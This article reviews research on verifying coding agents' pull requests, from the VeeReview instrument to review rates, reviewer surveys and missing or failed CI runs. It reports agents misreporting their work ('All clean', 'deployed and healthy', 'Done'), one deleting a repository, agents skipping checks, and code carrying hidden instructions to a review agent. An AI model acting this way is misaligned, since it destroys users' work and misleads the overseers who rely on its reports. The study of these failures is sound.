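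Telling agents at the start of a task to check their work had only a modest effect, changing average success by between -1.1 and +3.9 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks and where the instruction appeared. In one run with the instruction, an agent deleted a repository to prepare for another test and lost part of a working solution. A separate model that examined the result, ran its own checks and returned its findings raised average success by 3.9 to 9.5 points. If the date-parser maintainer wants an AI system to check the fix, a separate reviewer is probably a better choice than the agent that wrote it.

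Agents also don't always act on what they find. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models repair tasks and broke the working environment, for example by blocking edits to the source files. In the cases that only outside help could resolve, agents gathered enough evidence to show they needed help in 98.6% of runs, but in about a third they carried on until they ran out of steps. Those agents could have stopped earlier and marked their work as unverified.

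The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, and the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The handover notes nearly always identified the obstacle. But according to the AI model that graded them, 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress, which includes what it had changed and whether it had tested the changes. Reviewers need those details, and a description with a field for "not tested, and why" might get them more reliably than an open request for a summary.

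### Questions to put to a claim

Yang and colleagues suggest questions for developers to ask before accepting an agent's work. For a claim about testing, four of these questions are enough to find most of the problems in their examples.

1. Which command? One agent ran a code checker, kept only the summary line of its output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear next to warnings. For the date parser, the maintainer needs the exact command, including anything that filters the output or selects some of the tests.

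2. On which revision? Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the previous version. The maintainer should compare the revision in the test output with the head revision.

3. Under which conditions? An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that it belonged to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. In the real program it hung. For the date parser, the conditions include the time zone and language settings.

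4. Does the result support what the author says? An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted to update hadn't changed.

A good answer can admit that some checks have not been run. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that it started with the stand-in and that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". Reviewers should welcome such a statement because it identifies the next check to run. Penalising it would teach authors, and perhaps agents, to leave it out.

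The maintainer can't answer any of the first three questions from the claim "all tests pass", and so can't properly ask the fourth. The maintainer could ask the agent for the command and its output, but the reply would be another claim, and the agent might have to rerun the tests anyway. In a small library, it is quicker for the maintainer to check out the head revision and run the tests, and the result doesn't depend on the agent's account.

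## Measuring whether the evidence fits the change

The maintainer could run the date-parser library's tests on the head revision to find out whether the 41 existing tests pass. If none of them gives the parser 29 February, forty more that also omit that date wouldn't help. The number of tests or successful check runs is therefore weak evidence about a change unless they cover what the change altered.

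In performance work, reporting evidence is much more common than reporting a measurement that fits the change. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 agent pull requests meant to improve performance with 1,130 human ones, dated December 2024 to June 2026. Three language models voted on whether each pull request reported any evidence for its performance claim, and 82.3% of the agent pull requests and 80.6% of the human ones did. Only about half of those gave a number, and 34.5% gave one for something that this kind of change should improve. If the expected effects were shuffled among the types of change, 23.7% would match by chance.

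Evidence can also cover the benefit of a change and omit its drawback. A cache saves time by storing results, but it uses memory. Of 96 caching and buffering changes with a measured gain, such as a shorter running time, only 29 also included a figure for memory use.

### Four pairs of work and evidence

VeeReview, which Dautovi and Wu published in October 2026, is meant to measure this fit for every kind of code change. It draws on the V-Model from systems engineering, which pairs each level of design with a test at the same level. The last column of the table shows the probable results for the original date-parser fix, assuming its description links to the user's complaint.

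| Work | Evidence | What the pair covers | Date-parser fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Acceptance | A stated need, and evidence that the change meets it | Build-only |
| System design | System test | A change to how the whole product behaves or runs, and an end-to-end test of it | Not applicable |
| Architecture | Integration | A change to an interface between parts, and a test that runs the parts together | Not applicable |
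| Module design | Unit test | A change to the logic inside one part, and a test of that logic | Matched |

Each pair gets one of five states:

- Matched: the pull request shows both the work and the corresponding evidence.
- Build-only: it shows the work but not the evidence.
- Verify-only: it shows evidence of a check but no work at that level.
- Unverified: the language model claimed to have found work or evidence, but what it cited isn't in the pull request.
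- Not applicable: the change doesn't involve that level.

The complaint about 29 February states a requirement, but "All tests pass" doesn't show that the parser now accepts the date, so the first pair is build-only. The two middle pairs don't apply because the fix doesn't change how the library runs or how other code calls it.

A fixed rule determines the result for the unit-test pair, and it is lenient here. The fix changes program logic and adds no test, but the library already has a file called `test_parser.py`. The rule accepts an existing test file whose name resembles that of the changed file, so it returns "matched", with a note that nobody updated the test. It would also return "matched" if the agent had edited any test file, even one for a different function.

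A language model judges the other three pairs. A program first extracts facts such as the linked issue, the changed files and the CI result, which the model must accept as given. The model must cite a file or another item for each claim, and the program confirms that the item exists. Nothing confirms that a cited test exercises the changed behaviour.

The definition of acceptance is also unclear. The model's instructions list closing the issue as an example of acceptance evidence, but the paper's worked example requires something separate from the issue link. If closing the issue counts, the line "Fixes #12" could supply both the requirement and the evidence that the change meets it.

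### Agent changes compared with human ones

Dautovi and Wu sampled 2025 agent changes from AIDev. For each one, they looked for a human change in the same repository, opened within 90 days of it and preferably of similar size. When choosing human changes, they excluded bots and anyone who had used an agent in that repository, but they couldn't detect AI help that left no trace. This produced 1,454 pairs from 741 repositories. They used Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model running on their own hardware, to judge the pairs.

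Before the main analysis, they had registered the hypothesis that agent changes would have higher build-only rates, especially for unit tests. The results went the other way on all four pairs. These are the build-only rates among changes to which the pair applied:

| Pair | Agent | Human | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance | 64.8% | 74.0% | Model |
| System design and system test | 56.8% | 70.1% | Model |
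| Architecture and integration | 61.2% | 64.5% | Model |
| Module design and unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% | Rule |

In the registered statistical model, the architecture difference was small enough to be chance, and the other three were not.

The rates don't cover quite the same kinds of change in each group. For example, the model considered the requirement pair irrelevant to 28.1% of human changes but 19.4% of agent ones. It also returned "unverified" about twice as often for human changes, so some of them weren't labeled "matched" because the model had cited something that didn't exist.

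### What the adjustment removes

Agent changes more often linked an issue (29.7% against 11.6% of human changes) and included test files (32.5% against 23.7%). They were also larger, with a median of 84 changed lines against 65. To see how much these differences mattered, Dautovi and Wu grouped the changes by issue link, included tests and size. They calculated the matched rate in each group, then averaged the rates as if agents and people had the same mix of changes.

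| Pair | Gap in matched rates (agent minus human) | After adjustment | Without adjusting for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance | +16.8 points | +6.8 | +7.2 |
| System design and system test | +18.0 | +10.7 | +12.7 |
| Architecture and integration | +16.3 | +10.8 | +13.0 |
| Module design and unit test | +6.1 | -1.2 | +3.1 |

The adjusted unit-test gap has a 95% interval from -3.9 to +2.4 points, so the data are compatible with no difference or a small one in either direction.

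For this pair, however, the adjustment removes much of what a reader would want to know. The rule counts every change that alters program logic and includes a test file as "matched". If 40% of agent changes and 30% of human changes include tests, and the rule matches 40% of the remaining changes in both groups to an existing test with a similar name, the matched rates are 64% and 58%. Adjusting both groups to the same share of changes with tests removes this six-point gap, even though the agents included tests more often.

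After the adjustment, the comparison is mainly between changes without tests, whose results depend on whether the repository already had a suitably named file. Whoever wrote the change may have had nothing to do with that. The last column, which Dautovi and Wu added because of this overlap, is more informative. About half of the original gap remains there, with an interval from -0.4 to +7.1 points, so it is unclear whether agents had a real advantage.

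### How the instrument failed its own test

These gaps are meaningful only if VeeReview's labels are right. Dautovi and Wu decided in advance that the labels had to agree with human ones at least 80% of the time on every pair. Two volunteers who had no part in the project each labelled all four pairs for 25 pull requests, for 100 labels per person. They then settled their disagreements together with Dautovi, who had built the instrument.

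| Pair | Agreement with rater A | Agreement with rater B | Agreement with the settled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance | 8% | 28% | 4% |
| System design and system test | 8% | 44% | 32% |
| Architecture and integration | 48% | 72% | 60% |
| Module design and unit test | 32% | 52% | 44% |

VeeReview failed on every pair, whichever labels it was compared with. The rule for unit tests did no better than the model on the architecture pair, so a mechanical method isn't necessarily accurate.

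The human labels were hardly a firm standard either. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, two people who each call 70% of changes "matched" at random will agree 58% of the time. If they actually agree 64.5% of the time, they beat chance by 6.5 percentage points out of a possible 42, so kappa is 0.065 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.15. Dautovi and Wu had required a kappa of at least 0.61, but the two raters' kappa was 0.154.

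The published counts show that the two raters understood the task differently. Rater A chose "matched" for 51 of the 100 labels and rater B for 22. The settled labels included 34 "matched" and VeeReview's included 15. For the requirement pair, one rater chose "matched" for 20 of the 21 merged changes but only one of the four unmerged ones, although the instructions were to ignore whether a change was merged. Perhaps the word "acceptance" encouraged this, since a merged change has been accepted in the everyday sense.

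The agreement is too weak for the low scores to show how accurate VeeReview is. The scores may reflect errors by VeeReview, errors by the raters, or categories too vague to apply consistently.

VeeReview also gave inconsistent results. The researchers ran it three times on each of 19 pull requests, with the same input and the model's temperature set to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its output. A pair's state changed in 56 of 228 comparisons between runs (25%). In a separate comparison, the rule always gave the same answer, while the model's states changed 26% to 39% of the time. A majority vote over three runs reduced the changes only from 21.1% to 17.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

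Other models are steadier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models choose the better of two answers ten times, also at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one set of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Choosing between two answers is a different task from sorting evidence into states, but the figures suggest that a better judge could remove much of the instability, though it would not resolve the raters' disagreements.

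### What a model judge responds to

The average gap in matched rates was 17 points on the pairs the model judged and 6 on the one pair the rule decided. Dautovi and Wu conclude that a model reading pull requests partly measures how their authors present them. A tidy description with an issue link and a list of checks gives the model more to cite, even if no one did more testing.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The rule covers unit tests, the model covers other kinds of evidence, and agents may actually have supplied more of that other evidence. A direct test would be to give the model the same diff with two different descriptions and see whether the states changed.

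In a related experiment, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (*Bias in the Loop*, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code and varied only the wording around them. Adding a distraction to the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test code from 77.46% to 62.51%.

VeeReview's written explanations also need checking. In 21 of the 77 cases where the model wrote that a change had added no test, the diff contained a test file. The model had received that fact before it started.

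### A narrower question, an executed check and a sound reference

People agree more when the question is narrower. In an earlier stage of their work, Peng and colleagues had two people decide whether a pull request reported any evidence for its performance claim. The two raters reached a kappa of 0.62, even though they saw only the cases on which two models had disagreed. A rater can answer that question by finding a passage, whereas deciding whether a requirement has "acceptance evidence" requires judging how much evidence is enough.

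For the date parser, a project could replace the acceptance question with "Does the pull request show the result of parsing 29 February on the head revision?" Two people would rarely disagree about the answer, but someone has to write a suitable question for each change.

Raters will still disagree on some cases, and forcing a single correct label on those cases can do harm. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that the usual way of validating a model judge can select one that performs as much as 34% worse than the best alternative. For ambiguous cases, it is safer to keep each rater's label and to allow "cannot tell" as an answer, an option VeeReview's raters didn't have.

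Reading a patch more carefully isn't enough to tell whether it works. In a study at Meta, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (*AutoRefine*, 2026) showed two teams of engineers 36 agent patches that had failed hidden tests, mixed with 20 that had passed. The engineers saw the title, summary and code, and spent about five minutes per patch. One team called only three of the 36 faulty patches incorrect, and the other only four.

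Shahidi and colleagues also used the results of executed tests to improve a model judge's instructions. The judge was given the correct patch alongside the agent's. Its agreement with the test results, on a scale much like kappa, rose from 0.36 to 0.60 on 85 held-out tasks. Without the correct patch, even the improved judge caught only 5 of 13 failures in another set. Reviewers of a new change also have no correct patch to compare it with.

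The improvement may not last, either. For another agent at Meta, new instructions raised the judge's agreement with the team's decisions from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent changes, but agreement fell from 0.50 to about zero on 16 older ones. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that a project should retest its judge whenever the agent or the way people use it changes.

A sound set of human labels would also make it possible to correct a judge's rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to do this using the judge's sensitivity, here the share of truly matched pairs that it calls matched, and its specificity, the share of unmatched pairs that it rejects.

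true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity labels half of all pairs as matched, the true rate is about 33% (0.2 ÷ 0.6).

A comparison of agents with people needs these numbers for each group, since the judge may be harsher on one of them. VeeReview's labels can't provide them. Against the settled labels, the judge's errors favoured agents by about 20 points, more than any gap the paper reported. Against rater B's labels they favoured agents by 11 points, and against rater A's they favoured people by 1 point. The judge's errors could therefore explain all of the agents' advantage on the model-judged pairs, or almost none of it.

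The most practical design probably uses a mechanical measure for whatever a program can establish and a model only for the rest. Diff coverage would be a better mechanical measure than a file name because it shows whether a test ran the changed lines. The mechanical measure still needs checking against human labels, given the 44% agreement on unit tests.

### Figures that can still be used

Some of VeeReview's figures remain useful if the wording stays close to what the instrument did.

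| Figure | Wording that the evidence supports | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 42.3% and 48.4% build-only for unit tests | A file-based rule found no related test for 42.3% of agent changes to program logic and 48.4% of matched human ones | "42.3% of agent changes were untested" |
| 32.5% and 23.7% with test files | Agent changes in the matched sample included test files more often | "Agents test more thoroughly" |
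| -1.2 points after adjustment | The rule found no clear difference between changes with similar issue links, tests and size | "Agents and people verify their work equally well" |
| Build-only rates on the other three pairs | A model judge that failed its calibration gave agent changes lower rates | "Agents provide better evidence" |
| 25% of states changed | One model changed a quarter of its states in a trial of 19 pull requests | "Model judges are wrong a quarter of the time" |

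None of the figures is a sound basis for judging a single pull request or ranking the agents. Most of the agents worked in different repositories, so a ranking would largely reflect differences between the projects.

The sample is also unusual because it includes only agent changes with a suitable human counterpart. Projects merged 55.8% of these, compared with 79.4% of the scored agent changes without one. Codex wrote 29.5% of the changes with a counterpart and 78.5% of those without. The rates therefore describe projects where people and agents work side by side, not agents' work in general.

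They may be out of date as well. Peng and colleagues found that among agents' performance changes with evidence, the share relying mainly on benchmarks (measured test runs) rose from 31.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later, about the same as the share for people's changes. Peng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents were measuring more or had only learned to write as if they were.

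## How much human review agent changes receive, and what reviewers ask for

Careful human review can partly make up for a missing check run. The date-parser maintainer could read the 84 changed lines, work out what happens to 29 February in 2027, 2028 and 2100, and merge the fix with some confidence. It is hard to say how often developers do this, because no one seems to have published a count of agent changes that had neither a check run nor a human review.

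The sample behind the main CI count allows a rough estimate of how many agent changes merged with neither a check run nor a review comment. Of the 6,819 merged agent changes that Cynthia and colleagues studied, 1,501 (22%) had review comments. About 18% of the changes in the CI count had no check run. If comments were as common on those changes as on the rest, roughly 14% had neither. The true share could be well below that if developers read unchecked changes more closely, or well above it if they merged small edits that seemed to need neither tests nor discussion.

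### How many changes have a recorded review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the reviews on all 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's curated subset, merged or not.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

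The 61.4% is the share without a recorded review of any kind, and the share without a human review is 84%. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), a study of later repairs to merged changes, misquotes the 61.4% as the share without a recorded human review.

Neither figure shows that developers neglect agents' work in particular. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent changes and 30.8% of human ones. In the remaining repositories, which had no human changes, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agent changes. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or type of the changes, but it suggests that the low overall rate depends a lot on which repositories the agents worked in.

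The kind of review differed more than the amount. In the shared repositories, about 26% of people's comments on agent changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human changes. Someone who gives such an instruction has noticed a problem but may not have read the rest of the code. Most of the other comments fell into a category that combines detailed criticism with "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and "thanks", because the researchers couldn't reliably separate them. Recorded close inspection by people was therefore probably rarer than the 16% suggests.

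Human review of agent changes may have become more common since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged changes in public repositories. The share of agent changes merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the human level of about 14% by early 2026. In Duma and colleagues' data, however, 69% of human changes had no recorded human review. That figure includes unmerged changes, but the gap is so large that the two studies probably also define review differently, so readers shouldn't combine their rates.

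Agarwal and colleagues also found that, for 40.1% of agent changes, only the developer who had started the agent examined the change. The comparable figure for human changes was 21.5%. Whether agent changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

### When one person requests, reads and merges

The developer didn't write the code, so they may notice things its author would miss. But they also chose the task, may have watched the agent work, and presumably want the result.

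Most agent changes in 2025 seem to have involved only one person. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) classified 25,264 closed pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the change and added commits to it, and in another 9.8% a single developer reviewed it without adding any. The count printed beside the 78.9% is 19,488, which is 77.1% of the total, so one of the numbers may be wrong.

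These results seem to conflict with those of Duma and colleagues, who used the same dataset. The results probably differ because Raida also counted people who merged or closed a pull request as participants, so a "reviewer" may only have clicked a button. Some of the added commits may also have come from agents, because Raida counted a commit as human unless its author, committer or message contained a word such as "codex" or "claude", and agents often commit under a developer's name. The 78.9% is reasonable evidence that one person handled the change, but not that this person read or edited the code.

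Raida told Help Net Security that even small teams with more than 30 agent changes in the three months mostly relied on one reviewer (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, 2026). Projects merged 81.2% of the changes that one person handled and 80.3% of those that involved several. The data don't show which group had more faults after the merge.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that 77.5% of merged agent changes were merged by the same account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of merged human changes. They warn that this may limit independent oversight and suggest that projects consider requiring third-party approval.

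Part of the gap comes from how agents use accounts. Codex, which produced about two thirds of these agent changes, often works through the account of the developer who runs it. If that developer merges the change, GitHub shows the same account submitting and merging it, although an agent wrote the code and a person accepted it. Copilot has its own account, so if the same developer merged a Copilot change, GitHub would show two accounts. Cynthia and colleagues instead looked for the person behind the agent, and found that the developer who gave the agent the task nearly always merged the result.

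People also often merge their own work without approval. *Merged, Not Measured* compared human and agent changes within the same repositories and found that someone other than the author approved 53% of the human changes and 35% of the agent changes. Projects merged 61% of the human changes that lacked this approval, but only 12% of such agent changes. The author usually merged the unapproved human changes. An agent that can't merge its own work has to wait for someone to do it, but a developer who runs an agent from a maintainer's account can merge the agent's changes without waiting.

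### Why a missing review does not prove that nobody read the code

A developer can read and test a change, then merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues acknowledge this, but they treat every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so their count of reviewed pull requests can also miss approvals that have no text. Developers also read some code before a pull request exists, for example when they reject an agent's first two attempts and let it submit the third. Colleagues may also discuss a change in a call or chat.

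Suppose the date-parser maintainer reads all 84 lines, tries three dates, and merges the fix without comment. The studies would classify this merge in different ways:

| Study | What it counts | The date-parser fix |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Review comments | Not reviewed |
| Raida | People who took part, including by merging | One person |
| Yoshioka and colleagues | Whether one account opened and merged the change | Yes if the agent used the maintainer's account, no if it used its own |
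| Cynthia and colleagues | Whether one developer gave the task and merged the change | Yes |

Every entry in the table would be the same if the maintainer had merged the fix without opening the diff. A missing review record, like a missing check run, therefore doesn't show whether the work was done. A recorded review can wrongly suggest that a person reviewed the change, since it may come from an agent using a person's account, as Manji found.

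### What reviewers say they need

A survey that Rahman and colleagues published in October 2026 asked reviewers for their reasons, which repository records don't contain. The researchers recruited 239 respondents from 31 countries by emailing reviewers from AIDev repositories and developers from other established projects, and by advertising on LinkedIn. About 78% of the respondents had reviewed at least 10 AI-authored pull requests, and nearly half had reviewed more than 40.

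The survey asked each respondent matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. The researchers could compare each person's answers about the two kinds, so a group of unusually strict reviewers couldn't by itself create a difference between them.

Of the 239 survey respondents, 64.9% rated their initial trust in AI-authored changes lower than in human changes, 24.3% rated it the same and 10.9% rated it higher. When asked directly about evidence, 61.1% said they required more of it for AI-authored changes, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less.

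Two questions were about the decision to approve. One was what most often convinces reviewers that they have verified a change enough, and the other was what they usually do when part of a change is probably right but they can't verify it in time.

| Question | Answer | Human changes | AI-authored changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is enough to approve? | Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
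| | Own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| | An explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| What if part remains unverified? | Block the change until it is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| | Ask for specific evidence first | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| | Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| | Approve and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The differences for explanations and for asking another reviewer could be due to chance. The others are too large for that.

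Respondents could give only one answer to the question behind the fall from 41.0% to 23.8%, so the fall doesn't mean that reviewers lose interest in tests when an agent wrote the code. Elsewhere in the survey, 65.0% said they run or inspect the tests to verify complicated logic in AI-authored changes, compared with 52.1% for human-authored ones. Reviewers seem to use tests more on AI-authored changes but are less willing to rely on them alone. That is sensible if the agent also wrote the tests, since the code and the tests may rest on the same mistake. A reviewer checking a date parser this way would run the test for 2028 and then work out what the code does with 2100.

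Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on them. For AI-authored changes, running the code locally rose from an average rank of 6.0 to 4.9, while working out the intent from the description fell from 3.0 to 4.0. A reviewer who runs the code produces the kind of evidence that a missing check run would have provided, but the next reader won't find it unless the reviewer writes down the command and the result.

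The survey also asked what makes reviewers pause and what they would like to have at the start. Respondents cited missing or weak tests about equally often for human changes (47.7%) and AI-authored ones (46.9%), but they cited unclear ownership about twice as often for AI-authored changes (29.3%, against 14.6%). For AI-authored changes, they most often asked for a clear statement of intent and constraints (47.7%), followed by a minimal reproduction of the problem or a test written first (37.7%). They also wanted a summary of which parts AI had generated and which a person had edited (35.6%, against 11.7% for human changes), and a statement from someone able to explain and maintain the code (33.9%, against 16.3%).

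More respondents also based their trust on the expertise of the person who prompted the agent (57.5%) than on the reputation of the AI tool (32.3%). Of the 158 who said AI-authored changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. Fewer (15.8%) complained of weak or misleading tests and explanations. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

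The survey's layout may have exaggerated the contrasts. The question about human changes always came first, with the AI version on the same page, so respondents could see that the researchers were looking for a difference. They may also have pictured larger or riskier changes for AI. But when asked what is enough to approve a change, about half gave the same answer for both, which suggests that they weren't simply answering as they thought the researchers expected.

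### Why strict answers and sparse records can both be true

Reviewers can report high standards even though most agent changes in AIDev have no human review on record, because the two sets of data describe different people. Many of the respondents had a history of reviewing other people's work, whereas the developer who requested the typical agent change in 2025 also handled it. Someone could easily demand a lot of evidence from a stranger's agent and merge their own agent's work after a quick look.

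The projects also differ. Rahman and colleagues recruited partly from Apache and other mature projects, while AIDev's curated subset includes any repository with more than 100 stars and some agent activity. AIDev's records date from 2025 and the survey from 2026, when developers had more experience of agents' mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code edit labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect edits when the code was complex. Reviewers may overestimate how much knowing that AI wrote the code changes the way they review it.

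Still, some reviewer behaviour matches what respondents say. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. The lower rate of third-party approval in *Merged, Not Measured* also fits with reviewers holding AI-generated code to a higher standard. The caution that respondents describe may be real but apply mainly when a second person reviews the change at all.

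Many organisations haven't decided what that second person should do. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Only 14% said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 47% said it relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

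### Whether people still need to inspect the code

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that mandatory human review should end for most changes. The paper presents no new data but gives three reasons. First, agents can serve the purposes of review, such as finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge, faster and more cheaply than people can. Second, human review of agents' code gives false assurance. The code looks plausible, the tests pass and close reading takes too much effort, so people approve changes out of habit while the queue grows. Third, review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and people will have fewer defects left to find as agents get better at finding them.

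Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review routine changes and call in a person when it is uncertain or the risk is high. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must take legal responsibility.

The second part of the argument has some experimental support. In Shahidi and colleagues' test at Meta, engineers who only read faulty agent patches missed most of them. But this result supports running the code at least as much as it supports having an agent read it.

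The claim that agents already review as well as people is weaker. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the agent changes that only review agents had examined and 68.4% of those that only people had examined. People may choose to review the more promising changes, so the gap doesn't show whose reviews are better. However, in 60% of 98 unmerged changes that only agents had reviewed, at most 30% of the comments were useful. Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning the same input gives the same result, but the model judge that Dautovi and Wu used was not deterministic.

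Monperrus accepts that a review agent may miss a defect and approve the change without expressing doubt. To address this, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before a merge, and training them to admit when they don't know. A review agent may also overlook the security flaws that a similar model tends to introduce, so Monperrus recommends review models that specialise in security. Someone could also hide instructions in the code that persuade the review agent to approve it, and this problem has no complete solution yet.

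Even if Monperrus is right, the argument doesn't justify merging the date-parser fix based only on "all tests pass". The proposed agent approval would come with test coverage, security results and a record of the agent's reasoning. A project that dropped human review without adding these would have neither a human check nor the evidence that is supposed to support agent approval.

Those who want a person to make the final judgement mostly welcome agents as review assistants. According to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a guide GitHub published in May 2026 recommends automatic review as a first filter, not as a replacement for human review. GitHub's reason is that agents lack information about a system's past failures, the history behind its unusual cases, and operating limits not recorded in the repository. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, uses agents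 to sort incoming pull requests but argues that the slow step is now "a person being confident the change is right". The amount of review needed for that confidence depends on the project, and Osmani distinguishes a solo developer with no users from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application.

Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, takes a position in between. Bakker argues that the developer who opens a pull request is responsible for it. They must understand its effects and risks, though not every line, and test it properly, with agents' help if they like. Once they have done so, Bakker sees little point in a colleague searching the same code for bugs. On this view, a change that only one person handled is acceptable if that person understood and tested it, but the 2025 records rarely show whether they did.

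Review also helps a team understand its code. Agarwal and colleagues analysed a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review and built a theory of how agents affect it. Many of the writers worry that shallow or automatic review leaves a team with code that nobody understands, which makes the team worse at reviewing the next change. These are opinions, not measured effects. Monperrus also sees a risk to the informal exchange of knowledge and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace it.

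How much a human reviewer adds therefore depends on what they must know to judge the change. An agent can work out which years have a 29 February, but it is less likely to work out whether the date-parser library should accept 29 February 1900, a nonexistent date that some spreadsheets contain. The answer depends on what the library's users do with their data, and the maintainer may be the only one who knows.

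## Reading an absent result, a failed one and an inconclusive one

The date-parser maintainer has a fix with no check run, and can merge it, reject it or run the tests first. The best choice depends on why the run is missing, which the maintainer can often find out in a minute or two.

### Why a check run may be absent

Most causes leave a sign that a reviewer can look for.

| Cause | Sign | How to read it |
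|---|---|---|
| The project has no CI | The repository has no workflow files, and neighbouring pull requests have no results either | No information about this change |
| A filter skips documentation | The diff contains only text, and similar changes also lack runs | Harmless |
| The project tests only changes to its main branch | The pull request targets another branch | Harmless if the code gets a run before it reaches the main branch |
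| The run is waiting for permission | The page shows an "Approve and run workflows" button | Harmless before the merge, a warning after it |
| The branch conflicts with its target | GitHub reports a conflict | Harmless, since someone has to resolve the conflict before merging |
| The agent ran the tests in its own environment | The description or session log gives a command and its output | Weak evidence in the change's favour |
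| GitHub has deleted the record | The run would be more than 410 days old | No information |
| Someone merged before the run began | The run started later than the merge | A warning about the decision |
| Someone switched the checks off for this commit | The commit message ends with an instruction to skip them | A warning if the diff contains code |

In a project without CI, no change has a CI run, whether it is sound or faulty, so a missing run isn't evidence against any particular change. But as far as anyone can see, the change is still untested, so the reviewer has to run the tests or read the code more carefully.

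If a filter skipped a check, the diff is worth a quick look. Filters usually go by file path, so one that skips the `docs` folder also skips any script kept there.

A run waiting for permission is the easiest case, because the maintainer only has to read any edits to the workflow files and then approve the run. If someone merged the change without approving the run, the missing test result is a warning sign, because they could easily have got one first.

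Merging a change before its checks have run reflects badly on the decision to merge, but the code may still be sound. In the stack of pull requests at Bashi AI, all six checks that ran after merge passed.

The worst sign is probably a failed result followed by an absent one. For example, the first two commits of a pull request might fail `test`, and the third might have no run because its commit message included an instruction to skip the checks. An agent told to get rid of the failures, or a developer in a hurry, might do this without fixing anything. The reviewer should assume that the failure still stands until a run on the head revision passes.

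For the date parser, the maintainer would look first for the button and then at neighbouring pull requests. If those have runs and this one doesn't, the maintainer would next check the commit message and the workflow files. If none has a run, the library probably has no CI, and the maintainer can run the 41 tests on a laptop.

### Why a failed check isn't proof of a defect

A failed run can also have a cause unrelated to the code. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated a long proof from quantum computing theory into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. From mid-May to mid-July 2026, three automatic audits checked the agents' pull requests for shortcuts, such as a theorem that assumes what it is supposed to prove. Of 4,113 runs, 49 failed. In 42 of those, the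 server had timed out, had failed to fetch the code or had run a job with empty steps. The other seven failures came from the audits themselves.

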